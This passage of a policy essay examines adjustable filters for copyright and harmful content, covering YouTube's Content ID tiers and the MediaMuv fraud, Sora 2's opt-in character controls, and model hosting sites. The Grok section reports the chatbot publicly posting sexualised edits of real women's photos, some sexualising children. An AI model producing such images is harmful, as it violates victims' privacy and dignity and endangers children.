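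The pressure from losing customers is also likely to be weak for copyright refusals in particular. Most people choose a chatbot for its writing, its coding or its price and would not leave over a refused carol, so the chance that a refusal leads to a cancellation may be far below 1%. Rivals' filters may be just as strict if all the large companies fear the same lawsuits. Many people also do not choose the model themselves. A student uses the chatbot the school provides, and a customer of the party app gets whichever model the party-planning company has picked. The company could switch developers, but it would first have to hear about the refusals, and most users will search for the carol on the web instead of complaining.

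## What happens when restrictions can be changed

A setting that adjusts a filter can help people whom competition doesn't, because someone can use it to correct mistakes the filter would otherwise keep making. But whoever controls the setting can also use it in ways that benefit them and harm others. Upload platforms have had such settings for much longer than AI services, and YouTube gave the most powerful ones mainly to large rightsholders.

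### Who gets which tool on YouTube

Any copyright owner can use YouTube's public removal form. When deciding who gets stronger tools, YouTube considers how often owners need to act, what resources they have for managing their rights and how well they understand copyright.

| Tool | Who can use it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Public removal form | Any copyright owner | Requests removal of particular videos and can stop people uploading them again |
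| Copyright Match Tool | Creators who share in YouTube's advertising revenue, and anyone who has made a valid removal request | Finds likely copies, which the owner can ignore, ask YouTube to remove or raise with the uploader |
| Enterprise Copyright Match Tool | Owners who often need removals and have made many valid requests | Adds a search function and removal requests for many videos at once |
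| Content ID | Owners and service providers that YouTube has approved | Finds matches and automatically blocks, monetises or tracks them |

Copyright owners get access to stronger tools mainly by using the weaker ones well. According to YouTube's *Transparency Report*, a history of complete and valid removal requests is the primary sign that an applicant needs a stronger tool and understands copyright. Applicants for Content ID must also give evidence of their exclusive rights and agree to use only material they hold those rights to as references. YouTube's *Qualify for Content ID* warns that remixes, compilations and concert recordings often don't meet this requirement.

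Very few copyright owners have access to Content ID, YouTube's strongest copyright tool. TorrentFreak reports that in 2025, 7,626 rightsholders had access and 4,454 used it, while 295,531 used the public form. Yet those 4,454 accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site, averaging about 560,000 claims each. YouTube counted over 9,000 partners with access at the end of 2022, so the group has shrunk. It now regularly checks whether partners still need the system and moves some of them to weaker tools.

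YouTube defends these limits by pointing to abuse. In the second half of 2023, it rejected about 1% of removal requests made through the Copyright Match Tool as likely false claims of ownership, compared with about 6% of those made through the public form. A bad reference file in Content ID also does far more damage than one false request. Owners also need staff to use Content ID, because it sends them uncertain matches to review.

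These are good reasons to be careful about who gets Content ID, but that caution puts small owners at a disadvantage, as Bechtold and colleagues found with independent labels. A songwriter with a handful of songs can make claims through an approved service provider, but she has to pay its fee.

### Why most claims leave the video up

Content ID partners rarely use their power to block. They monetised over 90% of their claims in 2025, as they had in 2024 and in late 2022. By the end of 2024, they had earned more than $12 billion in advertising revenue through the system.

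YouTube presents the 90% as rightsholders' choice, but monetising is also the default, so the figure includes both rightsholders who compared the options and those who never looked at them. Many who never looked would probably have chosen to monetise anyway for the money, but we can't tell from the figure how many.

The monetise option doesn't make the matching any more accurate, and it makes false claims profitable.

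### The MediaMuv fraud

Jose Teran and Webster Batista, two men in the United States, looked for Latin music that nobody was yet monetising on YouTube. Through the company MediaMuv, they falsely claimed to own more than 50,000 song titles and collected about $23.4 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, in *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (2023). Both pleaded guilty. Teran received 70 months in prison and Batista 46.

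TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution* explains that MediaMuv used Content ID through another company that had access, and was never a direct member itself. The men used forged documents and other means to persuade both YouTube and this intermediary that they owned the music, according to TorrentFreak's *Man Pleads Guilty to $23m YouTube Content ID Scam*. YouTube trusted the intermediary, but an intermediary's good record is weak evidence that its clients are honest. Small owners also depend on such intermediaries, so YouTube could not end access through them without shutting out those owners too.

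Musicians noticed the fraud years before a grand jury indicted the two men in November 2021. TorrentFreak's *U.S. Indicts Two Men for Running a $20 Million YouTube Content ID* (2021) reports that people were complaining about MediaMuv on Google's support forums as early as 2017, and that one complaint drew more than 150 replies. One person wrote that MediaMuv was claiming musicians' own songs when they uploaded them.

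YouTube's dispute procedure is badly suited to this kind of fraud because the claimant, in this case the thief, reviews the first objection. Monetising the videos also attracted less attention than blocking them would have, because the videos stayed up and artists who had never collected advertising revenue had no payments to miss. About 800 artists eventually came forward, but some other victims may never have found out. The court ordered the men to pay the 800 artists roughly $3.4 million, about 14% of what the scheme had brought in.

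A company that lets someone control a setting therefore needs to verify that person's claims about their rights, and to keep checking after complaints. Suppose the party-planning company tells the developer that it has licensed a hit song. A forged licence could pass a paperwork check, so the developer should ask the music publisher to confirm it. An old carol needs less checking, since its publication date and its composer's date of death are usually public.

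Rightsholders' settings need the same checks. If AI companies let owners block songs or charge for them, someone could falsely claim to own a carol, then block every chatbot from printing it or collect a fee each time one did. Holding a new claimant's earnings for several months would make it less attractive to collect fees fraudulently and would keep money available to return to the real owner.

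### Sora 2 and the choice of default

OpenAI tried giving rightsholders settings for an AI service in 2025. On 30 September it released Sora 2, a model that generates video with dialogue and sound effects, along with an app for sharing the results (OpenAI, *Sora 2 is here*, 2025). Before the launch, OpenAI had told Hollywood studios and talent agencies that they would have to opt out explicitly if they didn't want their works to appear, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Ha (2025) cites in *Sam Altman says Sora will add ‘granular,’ opt-in copyright controls*.

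This policy lasted only a few days in its original form. Cartoon Brew reports that users made videos with characters from Rick and Morty and SpongeBob SquarePants, and that agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out. The law professor Mark Lemley told CNBC that many of the cartoon videos would infringe copyright and that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits" (*AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble*, 2025).

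On 3 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rightsholders more detailed control over how Sora generated their characters. Rightsholders would be able to block their characters, and OpenAI planned to share revenue with those who allowed them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI unveils copyright controls as Disney rejects Sora app* (2025). Content ID offers a similar choice between blocking and monetising, but an opt-in system blocks a work until its owner agrees.

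The default matters because many owners will never touch the setting. Suppose a service covers the works of 10,000 owners, of whom 6,000 would refuse permission and 4,000 would give it, but only one in ten in each group ever responds. (The numbers are invented.)

| Default | Owners who act | Owners whose wishes the service ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out: the service uses a work unless its owner objects | 600 refuse | 5,400 who would have refused |
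| Opt-in: the service blocks a work unless its owner agrees | 400 agree | 3,600 who would have agreed |

Opt-in produces fewer mistakes here, but only because more owners would refuse than agree. The mistakes also differ. Unwilling owners find their characters in other people's videos under opt-out, while under opt-in willing owners miss some income and users lose characters that nobody wanted to withhold. Opt-in can also block parodies and other lawful uses that don't need permission.

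*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) explains why so few owners are likely to act. Copies of a work can be all over the internet, including on sites the owner doesn't control, and nobody can keep up with every new AI system. Even a clear refusal may not stop a work from being collected. Websites can publish a file that lists the pages automated programs should not collect, but studies cited in the paper found that some programs ignored it, and that compliance fell as the instructions became stricter.

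One proposal is to check consent when a user makes a request, with refusal as the default. A rightsholder would set conditions in advance, and a software agent would work out what the user intended and compare this with the conditions. A songwriter could allow her lyrics on home-made birthday cards, for example, but not in advertisements. This would lead to fewer errors than a single on-off switch, which would force her to either refuse or allow every use.

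The agent would still have to rely on what the user says about the birthday card. A recorded song may also have a songwriter, several singers and a producer, each with different conditions, and one person's refusal could override everyone else's consent. A more serious problem is that Hutiri and colleagues want owners to control their style as well as their works, although copyright generally doesn't protect style. They work for Sony AI, and Sony owns a major record label, which may explain why their design gives rightsholders more control than the law does. A fair version would need an exception for parody and quotation that owners could not switch off.

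The opt-in controls covered only Sora's output, so they did not satisfy everyone. On 27 October, CODA, a trade body whose members include Japanese publishers and animation studios, asked OpenAI not to train on its members' works without permission. It argued that Japanese copyright law requires permission in advance, according to the Japanese incident log 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう (roughly, "let's remember who did what"). No setting for characters could meet that demand once OpenAI had trained the model on the works.

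Disney, which had rejected the app in October, later negotiated its own terms, agreeing to license more than 200 characters for AI video and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) adds that the deal involved stock warrants (rights to buy shares) and no cash licensing fee. When the default is refusal, a company that owns Mickey Mouse can negotiate a valuable deal, but a songwriter with one hit would probably have to accept whatever standard terms OpenAI offered.

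The deal collapsed before any money changed hands. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, which became unavailable on 26 April. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* reports that the company cited the demand for computing power and a shift towards research for robotics. Downloads had already fallen 45% by January, but the new controls may have contributed little to the decline, since many people lose interest in a novelty. The case is therefore better evidence about who could win concessions from OpenAI than about how well opt-in controls work.

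In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* described a plan to bring Sora back. According to a Chinese summary of the report, *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), OpenAI was negotiating with a start-up co-founded by the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, which wants to turn Sora into a professional film-making tool. The two sides had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would receive the model's parameters. If it did, it would need to decide which of OpenAI's promises to rightsholders to keep.

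### Grok and sexualised images

A more serious case involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less. Some of the images sexualised children. Grok posted many of the results publicly, often as replies to the women's own posts.

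On 9 January xAI limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. Subscribers could still make the same images, and British politicians objected that the change turned the abuse into a paid feature. Days later X announced that it would stop Grok's account from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

The EU then made a restriction of this kind compulsory by amending the AI Act to ban AI "nudification" apps. The European Commission announced that the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026.

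This harm differs from copyright infringement because the victims lost their privacy and dignity, not licence income, and paying them a share of the revenue would have been an insult. There is also far less lawful material to protect. Nobody should be able to make sexualised images of children, so a filter can block all of them without blocking anything legitimate. A filter that blocks every song lyric also blocks carols, quotations and licensed uses. The case for a fixed restriction is therefore much stronger here than for copyright, and the ban is a poor model for a copyright rule.

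Copyright holders can be in a similar position to the women in the photographs. The songwriter has no setting to change in the party app, just as the women had none. Both depend on a company that may earn money from the people using the feature, and both may learn of the harm only after it has happened. When xAI tightened its rules, it could prevent new images but not recall the ones people had already saved. A provider that plans to loosen a filter should therefore test the change on a few users first and watch for complaints, whatever kind of harm the filter prevents.

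### Sites that host modified models

A provider that runs a model on its own service can reverse a bad change to the restrictions. But once it publishes the model for download, other people can remove the restrictions and share the modified version. The sites that host these versions then have some control over who gets them.

Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, studied how three sites that host AI models handled difficult uploads: Hugging Face, which hosts many kinds of model; GitHub, which mainly hosts software; and Civitai, which specialises in image generators. Gorwa and Veale found that the sites made up rules as problems arose, with little legal guidance.

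In 2022, for example, Yannic Kilcher uploaded to Hugging Face a model he had trained on 4chan posts, after using it to post more than 30,000 messages on the forum. Three days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added more warnings and disabled the features that let people try or run it with one click. Staff later decided to block access altogether. One user objected that "a model is a tool", which was true, but Hugging Face still had to decide whether to distribute it.

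The first offer was a compromise between a fixed ban and no restriction. Removing a one-click button stops casual users but not skilled ones, which may be enough if casual users cause most of the harm. This protection will not last long for a model that anyone can copy and pass on.

Hosting sites make one part of copyright enforcement easier because a modified model on Civitai, unlike a chatbot's answer, is a file at a known address that the site can remove. If somebody trained an add-on to reproduce the songwriter's work and named it after her, she could find it and complain. The Hangzhou court expected this kind of attention from the site that hosted Ultraman add-ons. An add-on with an uninformative name is much harder to find, because a model's parameters don't match the fingerprint of a song. The site would have to run the model and examine what it generates.

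Gorwa and Veale also describe sites that limit access to some models or attach licences that forbid harmful uses. These measures help with people who identify themselves and follow rules, but do little about people who already have the file. A host that wants to prevent copying therefore has to act before a model becomes popular.

### Who changed the setting

Neither Sora nor Grok shows how often deployers and users change settings themselves, because in both cases the company changed the rules for many people at once. YouTube's 90% figure is also limited, because it includes owners who kept the default. To learn whether settings reduce errors, researchers would need to know who changed them, in which direction, and whether wrongful refusals or infringing outputs then became more common.

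Most of this could come from a simple log. Each entry should record the account that made the change, the time, the old and new settings, the apps or requests affected, the version of the filter in use, and the reason for the change, such as a licence for a particular song. For the publisher that switched off Azure's text filter, the log would show whether the filter was off when the assistant printed the rival's novel.

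Business software often keeps part of this record already. GitHub has an audit log in which an organisation's administrators can review changes to its Copilot policies. An employer can use it to find out who switched matching code from "Block" to "Allow", but a programmer whose code Copilot reproduced would normally have to sue and ask a court to order disclosure. By then GitHub may have deleted the entry, since it keeps the log for a limited time.

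YouTube must store each Content ID partner's policies, because its software applies them to every match. Its public reports give totals for claims, disputes and the use of each tool, but don't separate partners who chose to monetise from those who kept the default.

AI providers could publish similar totals without exposing anyone's conversations, because a log of settings need not contain prompts or outputs. The most useful figures would be the share of deployers who had switched off a copyright filter and the share of requests that went through without one. If one deployer in a hundred turned the filter off but handled half of all requests, the first figure alone would make the change look trivial, so the songwriter would have good reason to ask for the second.
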